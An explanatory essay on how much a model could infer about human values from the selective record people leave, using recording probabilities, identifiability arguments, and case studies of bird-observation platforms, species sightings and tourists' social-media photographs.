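# How much of human values a model can infer from what people choose to record

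## What a record can show about the people who made it

People photograph, write down and keep only a small part of what happens around them. The record is everything they make or keep that a computer could learn from, such as holiday pictures, diaries, news reports, books or files on a server. People find some things worth recording more often than others, so the record differs from their lives in systematic ways, which we call the selection pattern. A model, in machine learning, is a program that learns regularities from examples. How much of what matters to people could a model recover from the selection pattern alone?

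AI systems built to act on people's behalf need some account of what people want. One way to get it is to ask them, which economists do by offering people choices. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives examples: a car designer learns how much buyers care about cup holders, and an oncologist considering an amputation learns how a patient weighs mobility against years of life. This works for a single choice between things whose value is clear to the person choosing, but Russell sees no obvious way to extend it to choices between whole future lives. Asking also takes people's time, and it can't include the dead or people who decline to answer.

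The record is vast by comparison. *Value Faces* (2026) points out that large language models can now interpret messages, searches and purchases without special training for the task. People can therefore look for their own values in traces they left for other reasons. Researchers also use such traces to train models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) derives examples of preferred answers from ordinary web text and Goodreads book reviews, using what people choose to write about as a guide to what they want. The preferred answers drawn from the reviews, for example, focus on rich language and complex characters, as the reviewers do.

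### Russell's argument

Russell argues that if a preference had no effect on any choice a person made or might make, it would probably be meaningless to say that the preference exists. Choices must therefore carry information about preferences, however tangled the connection. Some of that information comes from watching people directly, but much more comes from what Russell calls the "vast human record" of books, films and broadcasts, nearly all of it about people doing things and other people being upset about it. Even Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper traded for barley give some insight into what people wanted. Russell also includes the physical world, because people have arranged it to suit themselves; a robot that infers preferences from the state of a room relies on the same idea. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a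 new approach*, he describes how a machine might use all this. Reading would give it a prior, a starting estimate of what humans in general want, which it would then refine for each person it dealt with, for instance when it learned that someone was a vegan.

Russell wants machines to interpret communications as moves in a game rather than believe everything they read, because the record includes propaganda and fiction, and people often have reasons to lie. Answering questions after his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he conceded that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", since they mostly concern kings, princes and other elites.

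Russell treats that bias as a difficulty for the machine to work around, but it also reflects people's choices. Somebody decided that a coronation was worth recording and a harvest supper was not, and on Russell's own premise that decision is evidence about preferences. But a reader of a chronicle of kings can learn a good deal about what chroniclers and their patrons thought important, and almost nothing about what ploughmen cared about.

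### Where events drop out

Suppose a village choir gives a concert. A model can learn from it only if someone notices the concert, someone records it, someone keeps the recording, and whoever assembles the training data collects it.

Some events go unnoticed because nobody has a way of seeing them. In *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, the statistician C. R. Rao (1984) gives the example of couples in which both partners carry the gene for albinism but who have no albino child. Investigators who find carriers through their albino children cannot tell these couples from any others, so they never count them. For other events, Rao writes, the chance of observation depends on how conspicuous they are and on the procedure the observer uses.

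What people record depends partly on their taste. Barriere (2024), in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, describes reporting bias, the gap between how often something appears in a dataset and how often it occurs in the world. Barriere attributes much of this gap to people's habit of documenting the unusual and assuming that the ordinary isn't worth noting. For example, a grandmother photographs a concert, but nobody photographs the thirty rehearsals before it.

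Things can survive in a record with or without anyone choosing to keep them. The US National Archives permanently preserves only 1% to 3% of the documents and materials that the federal government creates, and it picks them for their legal or historical importance. In Rao's example of skulls from ancient graves, nobody chose which ones survived intact. Researchers could measure capacity only in the intact skulls, so to check whether these were typical, they estimated the capacity of the broken ones from whatever length, breadth and height they could still measure. In at least two series, the broken skulls were larger on average. Small skulls had survived better, so averaging only the intact ones would have underestimated the original population's average capacity.

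A dataset also reflects the choices of people who collected the records but had no part in making them. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists several sources of bias in image collections: collectors take the top search results because these are easy to get, they draw on one platform and miss the others, and web crawlers have biases of their own. Printed photographs that were never put online can't be collected in any of these ways.

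If, to use invented figures, somebody with a camera notices half of such concerts, one in five of those is photographed, half the photographs survive, and one in a hundred survivors reaches a training collection, then the chance for any one concert is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. This is the recording probability, the chance that a thing of a given kind ends up in the record, given that it occurred. For a family album, it covers every step up to keeping the print, and for a training collection it also covers the crawler. Only part of this probability depends on what the choir's audience cared about.

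### Counts, rates and a baseline

Write $f(x)$ for how often things of kind $x$ occur and $p(x)$ for their recording probability. The share of the record that shows $x$ is then

$$\text{share}(x) = \frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y f(y)\,p(y)}$$

The denominator adds up the same product over every kind of thing, so that the shares sum to one. Each kind's share is therefore proportional to the numerator, $f(x) \times p(x)$. Rao generalized the idea in the 1960s, building on a 1934 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) mentions applications in astronomy, wildlife biology and oil discovery.

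Consider one person's year. It held 1,000 meals and 10 concerts, and the person photographed 50 of the meals and 8 of the concerts.

| | Occurred | Photographed | Share of the photographs | Recording rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 1,000 | 50 | 86% | 5% |
| Concerts | 10 | 8 | 14% | 80% |

This person has many pictures of meals largely because people have to eat, so there are many meals to photograph. A model that only counted pictures would infer that the person cares about food and has a mild interest in music. Dividing the counts by the number of occasions corrects for this, and shows that the person is sixteen times as likely to photograph a concert as a meal.

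The factor of sixteen is not robust, because it depends on what counts as one occasion. If a meal lasts half an hour and a concert three hours, the person took one picture for every 10 hours of eating and one for every 3.75 hours of music. Concerts still got more pictures per hour, but by a factor of less than three.

Survey researchers usually apply the formula in the other direction. They know $p$ because they designed the sample, and they use it to estimate $f$. Bit by Bit's *Probability sampling*, part of a textbook on social research, explains how this works for the Current Population Survey, which interviews too many people from Rhode Island and too few from California relative to their populations. Analysts can still estimate the national unemployment rate well by giving each Californian more weight and each Rhode Islander less. Someone who wants to learn what people find worth recording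 needs to estimate $p$, and has to get $f$ from another source.

A stranger who finds the album and knows nothing about its owner cannot work out the recording probabilities from it. The year in the table would produce these 58 pictures, but so would a year in which the owner photographed half of 100 meals and one in twenty of 160 concerts. In that second year, the owner was ten times as likely to find a meal worth photographing as a concert. Statisticians say that a quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The album alone does not identify the recording probabilities. A bigger album in the same proportions would give a more exact estimate of the product $f \times p$, but it still wouldn't show how to separate $f$ from $p$. Goldman and Tsotsos similarly note that adding images to a non-random sample does not make it representative.

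The stranger can rule out the second story by knowing, from outside the album, that people eat about three times a day. Independent knowledge of how often things happen, recorded or not, is a baseline. Even a partial baseline is useful. Suppose the stranger knows that the owner has a hundred meals for every concert but not how many years the album covers. If it covers one year, the owner recorded 5% of meals and 80% of concerts; if it covers two equally busy years, the rates are 2.5% and 40%. Either way, a concert was sixteen times as likely to be recorded as a meal. The recording probabilities are then identified up to scale, meaning that the stranger can determine their ratios but not their sizes. *Correlated fractional counting processes on a finite time interval* (2014) states the general rule for weighted distributions, which is that multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves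 the distribution unchanged.

### Why a rate is not a value

Even if the baseline is good and the 5% and 80% are right, the gap between them still needs explaining. People are more likely to photograph what they care about, since taking a picture takes a moment's effort and they make that effort more readily for things they want to remember. But they take fewer pictures when each one uses up something scarce. When a roll of film held 36 frames, few people used one on lunch. They also need a camera to hand and permission to use it. Some pictures are taken out of habit, as when a dieter photographs every plate for an app, and others are taken for friends, who are more likely to admire a stage than a bowl of porridge. Any of these other factors could produce the gap in someone who liked concerts and dinners equally well, so comparisons that hold them steady are better evidence of what a person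 values. If someone photographs one band and not another in the same hall, with the same phone and the same friends to impress, it is harder to explain the difference by anything other than the band.

Suppose the year also included two funerals where the family asked guests not to take pictures, so the recording rate for funerals is zero. The standard correction for uneven recording is to weight each recorded item by one over its recording probability, so that 50 pictures at 5% stand for 1,000 meals. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) explains that this correction requires a known probability for every observed point and a probability above zero everywhere. The camera ban leaves no funeral pictures to weight. The lack of pictures also reveals nothing about grief, since a grieving guest and an indifferent one would both have taken none. A model with information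 about the ban could set funerals aside as uninformative, but without it the model would rank them below breakfast, which was photographed more often. Any evidence of grief would have to come from another record, such as an order of service that someone has kept for thirty years.

People often confuse priorities, preferences and values. A priority is something people actually give attention, effort or space to, and a photograph is fairly direct evidence of one because somebody stopped to take it. A preference is a leaning towards one option over another, which a researcher can infer from what people choose (a revealed preference) or hear from them directly (a stated preference). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both kinds in young adults on social media, comparing how often they engaged with different types of news source with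 how they divided a set of coins among those types. A value is something people care about and would stand by on reflection.

People can reject, on reflection, the preferences their choices reveal. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts the choices people make among the options they notice with the ones they would make given adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Many people deplore the angry tone of online argument but still engage with outrage. Russell mostly avoids the word "values" because in ordinary speech it suggests the principles people use to settle moral dilemmas. He means something broader, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". His argument that the record is evidence about preferences therefore does not by itself show that a model could infer what people would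 endorse.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires knowing their circumstances. In Russell's example, an official demands bribes because his salary is too low to pay for his children's education. A machine watching him should conclude that he wants his children educated, but it can do so only if it knows about the salary and the fees. *Data for IRL*, an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour), groups the obstacles into systematically poor planning, false beliefs, and data too limited to reveal the goal. The funerals are a case of limited data. The concerts may involve a false belief, since the album's owner photographs eight in ten of them expecting to look at the pictures later, and never does. A year later, the owner might well wish they had put the phone away and listened.

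## Which birds volunteers photograph

American birdwatchers keep two large public records of the same birds, iNaturalist and eBird, and eBird comes close to being a baseline for iNaturalist. On iNaturalist, a nature app, people post photographs (or occasionally sound recordings) of any living thing they choose. On eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology launched in 2002, they submit checklists from birdwatching outings and must state whether each list is complete, meaning that it includes every species they were able to identify. Someone who finds pigeons dull can ignore them on iNaturalist but has to include them on a complete eBird list.

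Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021), in *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*, compared eBird and iNaturalist observations from the contiguous United States between January 2010 and May 2019. From eBird, they used only complete checklists from outings that lasted five minutes to four hours and covered at most five kilometres. In each state, they dropped any species that appeared on fewer than 1% of the checklists. That left 507 species, with about 256 million observations on eBird and 1.1 million on iNaturalist.

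For each state, the researchers plotted the number of iNaturalist observations of each species against the number on eBird, using logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. The line predicts how often people will post a species on iNaturalist, given how often birdwatchers list it on eBird. The residual is the gap between the actual and predicted figures. Because the scales are logarithmic, a species with twice as many posts as predicted has the same residual whether the prediction was 10 or 10,000.

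Across the country, eBird totals accounted for about 90% of the differences between species in iNaturalist totals, so people mostly post the birds they come across rather than choosing by taste. Callaghan and colleagues then tested whether four traits could explain the remaining differences: body mass, typical flock size, colour (how bright a bird is and how far from brown) and conservation status, which stood in for commonness.

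Heavy birds and birds that gather in flocks had more posts than expected from their eBird counts, and the evidence for both was strong. The evidence that common species also had more posts than expected was moderate, since the 95% confidence interval (−0.003 to 0.058) just included zero. Colourful birds had no detectable advantage. Even the effect of weight was modest. A bird ten times as heavy as another had about 12% more posts relative to its eBird count (an estimate of 0.049 with logarithms to base ten).

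### Large birds are easier to photograph

Callaghan and colleagues think Americans probably photograph big birds more often because they are easier to find and photograph, rather than because people like them more, though they say it is difficult to know. A smartphone will usually take an adequate picture of a large bird, while a small one may need a long lens. An eBird user can also list a wren after hearing it sing, whereas an iNaturalist user generally has to photograph it. In New York State, the species furthest below the line were the marsh wren, the American crow, the warbling vireo and two flycatchers, all of which people identify largely by ear. The house sparrow and the American robin, which are not glamorous but are easy to see, were among those furthest above it.

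Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees 40 herons and 40 wrens in a year, likes them equally and tries to photograph half of each. If 90% of the attempts on herons succeed and 15% of the attempts on wrens, the result is 18 pictures of herons and 3 of wrens. A model that knew exactly how many of each bird the person saw would find herons six times as likely to be recorded, and could wrongly infer that the person prefers them. A surplus of photographs may only show that the subject was easy to photograph. The same doubt applies to flocks, since a flock gives a photographer many chances at one good picture.

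Requiring a photograph can change how well whole classes of organism are represented, even if people's feelings about them stay the same. Koch, Hogeweg and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing citizen scientists' contribution to automated species recognition*, counted records per species for each class of organism in Norway. Insects were the most under-represented class in the records from all sources, but the third most over-represented among volunteers' records with pictures. Koch and colleagues suggest that both the animals' behavior and who reports them contribute to this difference. A casual reporter without special equipment can photograph a butterfly more easily than a bird, while the persistent ornithologists who supply most of the bird records tend to work from checklists and attach pictures less often.

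### Whether "engaging" birds are birds people like

Stoudt, Goldstein and de Valpine (2022), in *Identifying engaging bird species and traits with community science observations*, made a similar comparison and inferred more from it. They describe an iNaturalist record as passing through three filters. The bird must be present, a skilled observer must be able to see or hear it, and the person there must engage with it enough to document and post it. A complete eBird checklist involves only the first two, so the difference between the platforms should isolate engagement. They note that iNaturalist users have to be choosy because they probably come across hundreds of species of plants, animals and fungi for every organism they report.

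For each of 472 species, one study compared the odds that a new bird record would be of that species on iNaturalist and on eBird. It made the comparisons within hexagons about 40 kilometres across, to allow for the two groups of users visiting different parts of the country. The odds were significantly higher on iNaturalist for 52 species and significantly lower for 158. The Indian peafowl, the wild turkey and the burrowing owl were the most overrepresented on iNaturalist relative to eBird. Several shorebirds were among the most underrepresented, possibly because they gather in places where iNaturalist users post little, which hexagons of that size are too coarse to correct for.

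Stoudt and colleagues, like Callaghan and colleagues, found that larger birds were favoured on iNaturalist. A bird one standard deviation heavier than average, on a logarithmic scale, had about 36% higher odds of being reported there relative to eBird. But they also found that the odds rose by about 13% for each standard deviation of colour contrast, and by a similar amount for birds with restricted ranges. The two teams used the same websites and nearly the same years, so their disagreement over colour must come largely from how they measured and modelled it. Stoudt and colleagues left out species whose odds they could not estimate reliably. Putting these species back changed the trait results meaningfully, which they took as a good reason for the exclusion.

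Stoudt and colleagues answer the objection about ease mainly with the American crow. It is large, common and fairly bold, so it should be easy to photograph, yet it has far fewer iNaturalist records than its eBird count would suggest. This is evidence that ease of photography isn't the whole explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether people like crows, because people identify crows largely by ear. Someone who hears a crow behind a row of houses can add it to an eBird list but can't photograph it. Stoudt and colleagues suggest that people may ignore crows as a nuisance, which is also possible, but the comparison doesn't show whether people disliked the crows or just didn't see them. They acknowledge that a bird's charisma and the logistics of photographing it are probably correlated, and that they could not disentangle the two. Their 2021 preprint had a bolder title, *Identifying Charismatic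 Bird Species and Traits with Community Science Observations*. "Engaging" is easier to defend than "charismatic" if it means only that people did engage with the bird, which makes the bird a priority in the sense that they put effort into it.

A better test of which birds people like would remove the effort and expense of photographing them. Santangeli, Haukka and colleagues (2023), in *What drives our aesthetic attraction to birds?*, came close to this with a web application where people rated the appearance of birds in photographs from 1 to 10. More than 6,000 people gave over 400,000 scores. The raters didn't have to find a bird or own a long lens, and the analysis adjusted for photo quality. Small birds scored higher than large ones. Vivid colours, especially blue and red, raised the scores, as did long crests and tails.

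The evidence on size is mixed. In *Are we choosing the right flagships?*, Garnett, Ainsworth and Zander (2018) looked at which birds Australians placed among the five most attractive. Depending on the group of respondents, 25% to 33% of the choices were large birds, compared with 21% of all Australian birds. Small birds made up 16% to 21% of the choices, compared with 54% of all Australian birds. But 96% or 97% of the choices were common species, compared with 58% of all Australian birds. People may have picked from the birds they knew, and large birds are easier to get to know.

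The surplus of large birds on iNaturalist is poor evidence that people like them. Large birds are easier to photograph, which would produce the surplus on its own, and people who rated photographs preferred smaller birds. Colour is better evidence of liking, because bright plumage does less than size to make a bird fit the frame and the raters clearly enjoyed it, but only one of the two studies found that users favoured colourful birds. The surplus of birds with restricted ranges probably has little to do with looks, since Santangeli and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to widespread species. Stoudt and colleagues propose that users want to lengthen their "life list", the tally of species they have seen, or want help identifying a bird that is new to them. Someone might post a drab brown sparrow to learn its name, for example, without being fond of it.

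Callaghan and colleagues suggest a further check using eBird alone. Users can attach photographs to their checklists, so researchers could see which of the listed species have pictures. The list and the photographs would then come from the same person on the same outing, so differences between the two platforms' users would no longer affect the result. Some birds would still be easier to photograph than others.

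### How eBird is itself selected

*Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling and colleagues, 2015) explains that a complete checklist includes all the birds the observer identified. A beginner who can't tell one warbler from another may therefore submit a complete list with no warblers on it. Birdwatchers also choose when and where to go, and Callaghan and colleagues note that such volunteers favour weekends, mornings, the spring migration and easily reached places. *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery* (2021) describes eBirders converging on a place soon after somebody detects a rare bird there and losing interest once the sightings stop.

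Stoudt and colleagues caution that their results cover only people who already use the platforms, are interested in birds, and aren't kept from nature by poverty or other barriers. Countries with more users have more records on both platforms, according to *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research* (2026). A recording convention can also distort the baseline for a single species. Some eBirders don't count captive birds, which may partly explain why the Indian peafowl, often found in parks and on farms, came out as the most "engaging" bird in America.

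These problems matter in a particular way because the comparison is a ratio. If a species occurs $f$ times, and its recording probabilities are $p_i$ on iNaturalist and $p_e$ on eBird, then

$$\frac{\text{iNaturalist records}}{\text{eBird records}} = \frac{f\,p_i}{f\,p_e} = \frac{p_i}{p_e}$$

The comparison works because the unknown $f$ cancels, but any preference that the two groups of users share cancels too. If people on both sites are twice as likely to notice and report a cardinal as a sparrow, the ratio will show no preference for cardinals. Callaghan and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason they found no effect of colour, and recommend a comparison with structured surveys, in which mostly trained volunteers count birds at prescribed places and times. A second, fuller sample can reveal selection in many kinds of record, including published research, but only selection that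 the two samples do not share.

### Sightings without a baseline

Most species have no equivalent of eBird. For these, ecologists have museum specimens and chance sightings, which are called presence-only data because nobody recorded where they looked and found nothing. In *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) show a map of koala sightings clustered along roads and around cities, and say the clustering probably has more to do with people than with koalas.

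Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, set out exactly what such sightings can and cannot reveal. Suppose that the abundance of a plant depends on some feature $x$ of a place, such as rainfall, and is equal to $\exp(a + bx)$. Here $a$ sets the general level and $b$ describes how abundance changes with rainfall. Suppose also that the recording probability depends on another feature $z$, such as distance from a road, and is equal to $\exp(c + dz)$. The expected number of records is the product of the two:

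$$e^{a+bx} \times e^{c+dz} = e^{(a+c)+bx+dz}$$

Only the sum $a + c$ appears on the right. If the plant were twice as abundant everywhere and people were half as likely to record each one, $a$ would rise by $\log 2$, $c$ would fall by $\log 2$, and the records would look the same. As with the photograph album, more records would not help separate the two. One standard model returns a figure for total abundance, but that figure is the number of records in the file.

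The slopes $b$ and $d$ are easier to estimate, as long as $x$ and $z$ are different features and are not too closely correlated. When the same feature drives both abundance and recording, $z$ equals $x$ and the exponent becomes $(a+c) + (b+d)x$, so the sightings identify only the sum $b + d$. This nearly happens in southeastern Australia, where most people live near the coast and the climate also changes with distance from it. Fithian and colleagues estimated that the share of eucalypts that appear in the record fell from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to about 3 in 10 million in the rugged interior.

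The same algebra applies to differences between species. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use edelweiss and grass to illustrate that a plant may have few records because it is scarce or because observers prefer to record something else. If walkers in an alpine meadow posted 60 records of edelweiss and 30 of a certain grass, the grass could be scarcer than the edelweiss, or it could be more common but recorded less often because walkers prefer edelweiss.

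| | Edelweiss plants | Chance of recording each | Grass plants | Chance of recording each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow A | 200 | 30% | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| Meadow B | 6,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 1% |

In meadow A, walkers are 300 times as likely to record an edelweiss as a grass plant. In meadow B they have no preference, and edelweiss is more common than grass. In the formula, $x$ is 1 for edelweiss and 0 for grass. The records identify $a + c$ as $\log 30$, or about 3.4, and $b + d$ as $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Both meadows give this same value of $b + d$, since $b$ is −5.0 and $d$ is 5.7 in meadow A, while $b$ is 0.7 and $d$ is zero in meadow B.

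A small survey would let an ecologist estimate $b$ and $d$ separately. If the ecologist counted every plant in a few randomly placed squares and found 2 edelweiss and 300 grass plants, $b$ would be $\log(2/300)$, about −5.0. That leaves 5.7 for $d$, which is the 300-fold preference of meadow A. The ecologist would not need to know the meadow's size, because the survey identifies the recording probabilities up to scale. With only two edelweiss in the squares, though, the estimate is imprecise. Finding one more would lower the estimated preference to 200-fold, and finding one fewer would raise it to 600-fold.

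Fithian and colleagues met the same difficulty on a larger scale. They had surveys of 32,612 sites covering 36 species of eucalypts and their close relatives, but 4 of the species turned up at fewer than 20 sites. They assumed that the geographical pattern of recording was the same for every species, so that surveys of common trees could help to correct the records of rare ones. This assumption did not hold exactly, but it improved their predictions. They let the overall level of recording differ between species, and found that rarer trees had received substantially more effort. They could not have detected that preference without the surveys, because the extra records would have made the rare trees look less rare.

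Walkers may record edelweiss because they like it, and also because anyone can recognise it while one grass looks much like another. If liking contributes $d_1$ and ease of recognition contributes $d_2$, even a flawless survey of the meadow identifies only $d_1 + d_2$. The comparison of iNaturalist with eBird has the same limitation. Separating liking from ease takes an independent measure of one of them, such as the ratings that Santangeli and colleagues collected.

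### What mapmakers do now

Ecologists who map species with machine learning have far more sightings than they did a decade ago, but they still check their results against surveys. Arens and colleagues train models on about 90 million records of 5,771 plant species, many of them from volunteers, and test them on 53,336 plots where surveyors listed every plant. A model also needs examples of places where a species is absent, which the sightings don't supply. When Arens and colleagues used random locations as stand-ins, one model scored 80.1 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. When they used places where people had recorded other plants, it scored 85.5, because a spot where somebody noted ten other plants and no edelweiss is better evidence that edelweiss is absent than a spot nobody has visited.

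Van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, apply a version of this method to about 2 billion records of 100,000 species. They assume that observers at any given place put roughly the same effort into every species. The effort then cancels, and the model estimates each species' share of the organisms there. They acknowledge that this assumption is an approximation, and they call the error that remains when it fails "the irreducible cost of presence-only data". Removing that error would require records of what observers looked for and did not find.

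In the alpine meadow example, a model that assumes equal effort infers meadow B, which has twice as much edelweiss as grass. This may have little effect on a map of where edelweiss grows, provided that walkers favour it equally everywhere. But the model attributes the effect of the walkers' preference to the plant's abundance, so someone would still need to count the grass to learn what the walkers prefer.

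## Tourists' photographs compared with what tourists say they prefer

Bird records alone could not show whether people photographed a species because they liked it or because it was easy to photograph, but researchers can ask tourists what they prefer. In a study published online in 2017, a team in Helsinki compared what visitors to Kruger National Park in South Africa said they wanted to see with the pictures visitors posted on social media. In the University of Helsinki's announcement, *social media data can be used to understand tourists preferences for biodiversity*, the researchers report "no difference" between the two sets of preferences. They suggest that park managers could use social media where surveys are difficult or too expensive.

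In August 2014 the researchers approached tourists at random in the park's main camps and interviewed 563 adults. They also collected more than 13,600 pictures that visitors had posted on Instagram, where people mostly share phone snapshots, and on Flickr, which is popular with keen photographers. They sorted the pictures by hand. For each group of animals, they counted the pictures and calculated the average number of likes per picture. They also counted the users who had posted at least one picture of that group, so that someone who posted many would count only once.

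Large mammals came first both in the survey, where 95% of respondents favoured them, and in the pictures on both sites. Elephants, lions, giraffes and white rhinos were the most photographed. Someone with only the pictures would therefore have identified the main attraction correctly. The match was poorer for small mammals and amphibians, which had a smaller share of the pictures than of the stated preferences. The researchers point out that nocturnal and elusive animals are hard to see. On Flickr, small mammals received more likes per picture than any other group, so people may enjoy them more than the number of pictures suggests. But likes also depend on who follows the photographer, and the Flickr users in the survey were already more interested in small mammals than other tourists were.

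### What the test at Kruger could detect

The finding of "no difference" comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two lists of numbers. For any level, such as 10%, we can calculate the fraction of each list that is at or below it. The test statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the two fractions at any level. If five of eight groups each had 10% or less of the pictures, but only one of eight had 10% or less of the stated preferences, the gap at that level would be 4/8, or 0.5. The test also gives $p$, the probability of a $D$ at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference significant when $p$ is below 0.05.

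For the pictures on both sites together, $D$ was 0.5 and $p$ was 0.283. The test gives that $p$ for a gap of 0.5 between two lists of eight numbers, and the study mentions eight groups: large mammals, small mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives), plants and landscapes. Sorting sixteen numbers from two lists of eight can produce 12,870 patterns of which list each number came from. When the lists are alike, every pattern is equally likely, and 3,638 of them (28.3%) have a gap of 0.5 or more. The same method gives a $p$ of 0.087 for a gap of 0.625 and 0.019 for a gap of 0.75, so the gap would have had to reach 0.75 to be significant. Collecting more pictures would not have made the test more sensitive, because it would still have reduced them to eight numbers.

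A more serious problem is that the test takes no account of which number belongs to which animal. These invented figures show what can happen:

| | Share of stated preferences | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Large mammals | 50% | 1% |
| Landscapes | 20% | 2% |
| Birds | 12% | 3% |
| Small mammals | 7% | 5% |
| Reptiles | 5% | 7% |
| Plants | 3% | 12% |
| Arthropods | 2% | 20% |
| Amphibians | 1% | 50% |

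These tourists say they prefer elephants but photograph frogs. The two columns still contain the same eight numbers in a different order, so $D$ is zero and $p$ is 1, the best possible agreement on this test.

One of the Kruger comparisons produced a significant difference. When the researchers counted Flickr users rather than pictures, $D$ was 1.000 and $p$ was 0.0001, so every number in one list was larger than every number in the other. Two lists could rank the animal groups identically and still give that result if one had higher numbers throughout, so it does not show that Flickr users had different favourites. Comparing the order of the groups in the two lists would have tested this more directly. Large mammals came first in both lists, which is better evidence of agreement than any of the $p$ values, but it covers only one group out of eight.

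### Asking photographers about their own pictures

The people interviewed at Kruger were not necessarily the people who posted the pictures. Moreno Llorca, Méndez and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating tourist profiles and nature-based experiences in Biosphere Reserves using Flickr*, avoided that problem by questioning the photographers themselves. They studied two protected areas in southern Spain, the wetlands of Doñana and the mountains of Sierra Nevada. They judged what kind of experience each picture showed: landscape and species, culture and heritage, recreation and sports, or something else. They also used each photographer's whole gallery to judge which of these categories best described the person as a tourist. Then they wrote to 1,437 photographers, asking them to classify themselves and their pictures in the same way, and received 338 replies.

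*Diseño de herramientas de apoyo a la gestión de espacios naturales protegidos*, a doctoral thesis (Moreno Llorca, 2022), gives the detailed results. In Doñana, the researchers classed 43% of the pictures as culture and heritage and 51% as landscape and species, while the photographers' figures were 16% and 76%. A birdwatcher who photographs a chapel has taken a picture of heritage, but may still describe the outing as a day with birds. Only 129 of the 669 Doñana photographers replied, so part of the gap may also reflect who chose to answer.

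In Doñana, the researchers' labels for tourist type matched the photographers' own in 56% of cases. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Here it was 0.23, which implies that about 43% of cases would have matched by chance. In Sierra Nevada, 41% matched, and the researchers found no significant association between the two sets of labels. Yet the overall percentages had looked more alike in Sierra Nevada than in Doñana. This can happen when errors in individual labels roughly cancel out in the totals.

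The photographers' answers are also an imperfect standard. They replied in 2018 about pictures taken as early as 2004, and about a quarter of the replies concerned pictures more than five years old. Some people may have worked out what they had enjoyed by looking at the picture again. Moreno Llorca and colleagues recommend using both methods because either one alone can be incomplete.

### The visitors who post nothing

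At Kruger, 80% of the people interviewed belonged to at least one social network, and 16% of those used Instagram, or about 13% of everyone interviewed. Younger visitors were more likely to use Instagram, and older visitors were more likely to be interested in birds, so Instagram users' tastes may not be typical of visitors as a whole.

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 how to work out what such data can establish with no assumption at all about the people who are missing. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, explain the method for election polls. Let $s$ be the share of people a researcher observes, $m$ the share of those people who favour something, and $u$ the unknown share among everyone else. The share in the whole population is

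$$s\,m + (1-s)\,u$$

Nothing in the data limits $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer therefore lies between $s\,m$ and $s\,m + (1-s)$.

Suppose the pictures show that 90% of Instagram users at Kruger favour large mammals. With $s$ at 0.128, the lower bound on the share of all tourists who favour them is 0.128 × 0.9, or about 12%, which assumes that nobody else does. The upper bound assumes that everybody else does, which adds the remaining 87% and brings the share to about 99%. The width of this range always equals the share of tourists the researcher did not observe, however many pictures the others post.

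Nobody believes that every visitor without Instagram is indifferent to elephants. But that belief comes from outside the pictures, and the method shows how much of the conclusion depends on it. Dominitz and Manski describe several assumptions that would narrow the range. Applied to Kruger, they give:

| Assumption about visitors who are not on Instagram | Share of all visitors who favour large mammals |
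|---|---|
| None | 12% to 99% |
| Between 30% and 70% favour them | 38% to 73% |
| They differ from Instagram users by at most 10 percentage points | 81% to 99% |
| They have the same tastes as Instagram users | 90% |

Most readings of social media data use the last row without mentioning it, and pollsters often do the same. Dominitz and Manski examine a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part. By the usual calculation, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-party vote, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

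Weighting the Instagram users to match the ages of the park's visitors might not help. Dominitz and Manski point out that weighting works only if, within each age group, the people who are missing resemble the people who are present. A 70-year-old who posts on Instagram may not have the same tastes as one who doesn't.

The interviews at Kruger included people who post nothing, whose preferences the posted pictures can't show. These interviews are the reason to think that the true figure for large mammals is near the top of the range. The Helsinki team suggests that a park could replace its survey with a feed of pictures, but the park would then be unable to check the pictures against what visitors say they prefer.

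### Do photographs show where people go?

Parks count their visitors, so researchers can check whether the most photographed places are also the most visited. Researchers usually count the photographs in photo-user-days, where all the pictures one person posts from one place on one day count as one.

Wilkins, Howe and Smith (2021), in *Social media reveal ecoregional variation in how weather influences visitor behavior*, compared summer photo-user-days on Flickr with official visitor numbers at 108 US National Park Service sites. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.71. Mancini, Coghill and Lusseau (2018), in *Using social media to quantify spatial and temporal dynamics*, found that Flickr activity in Scotland's Cairngorms National Park rose and fell through the year with estimated visitor numbers. Along the Scottish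 coast, wildlife pictures were more common where people reported watching wildlife, but only when the researchers divided the map into squares at least 10 kilometres across.

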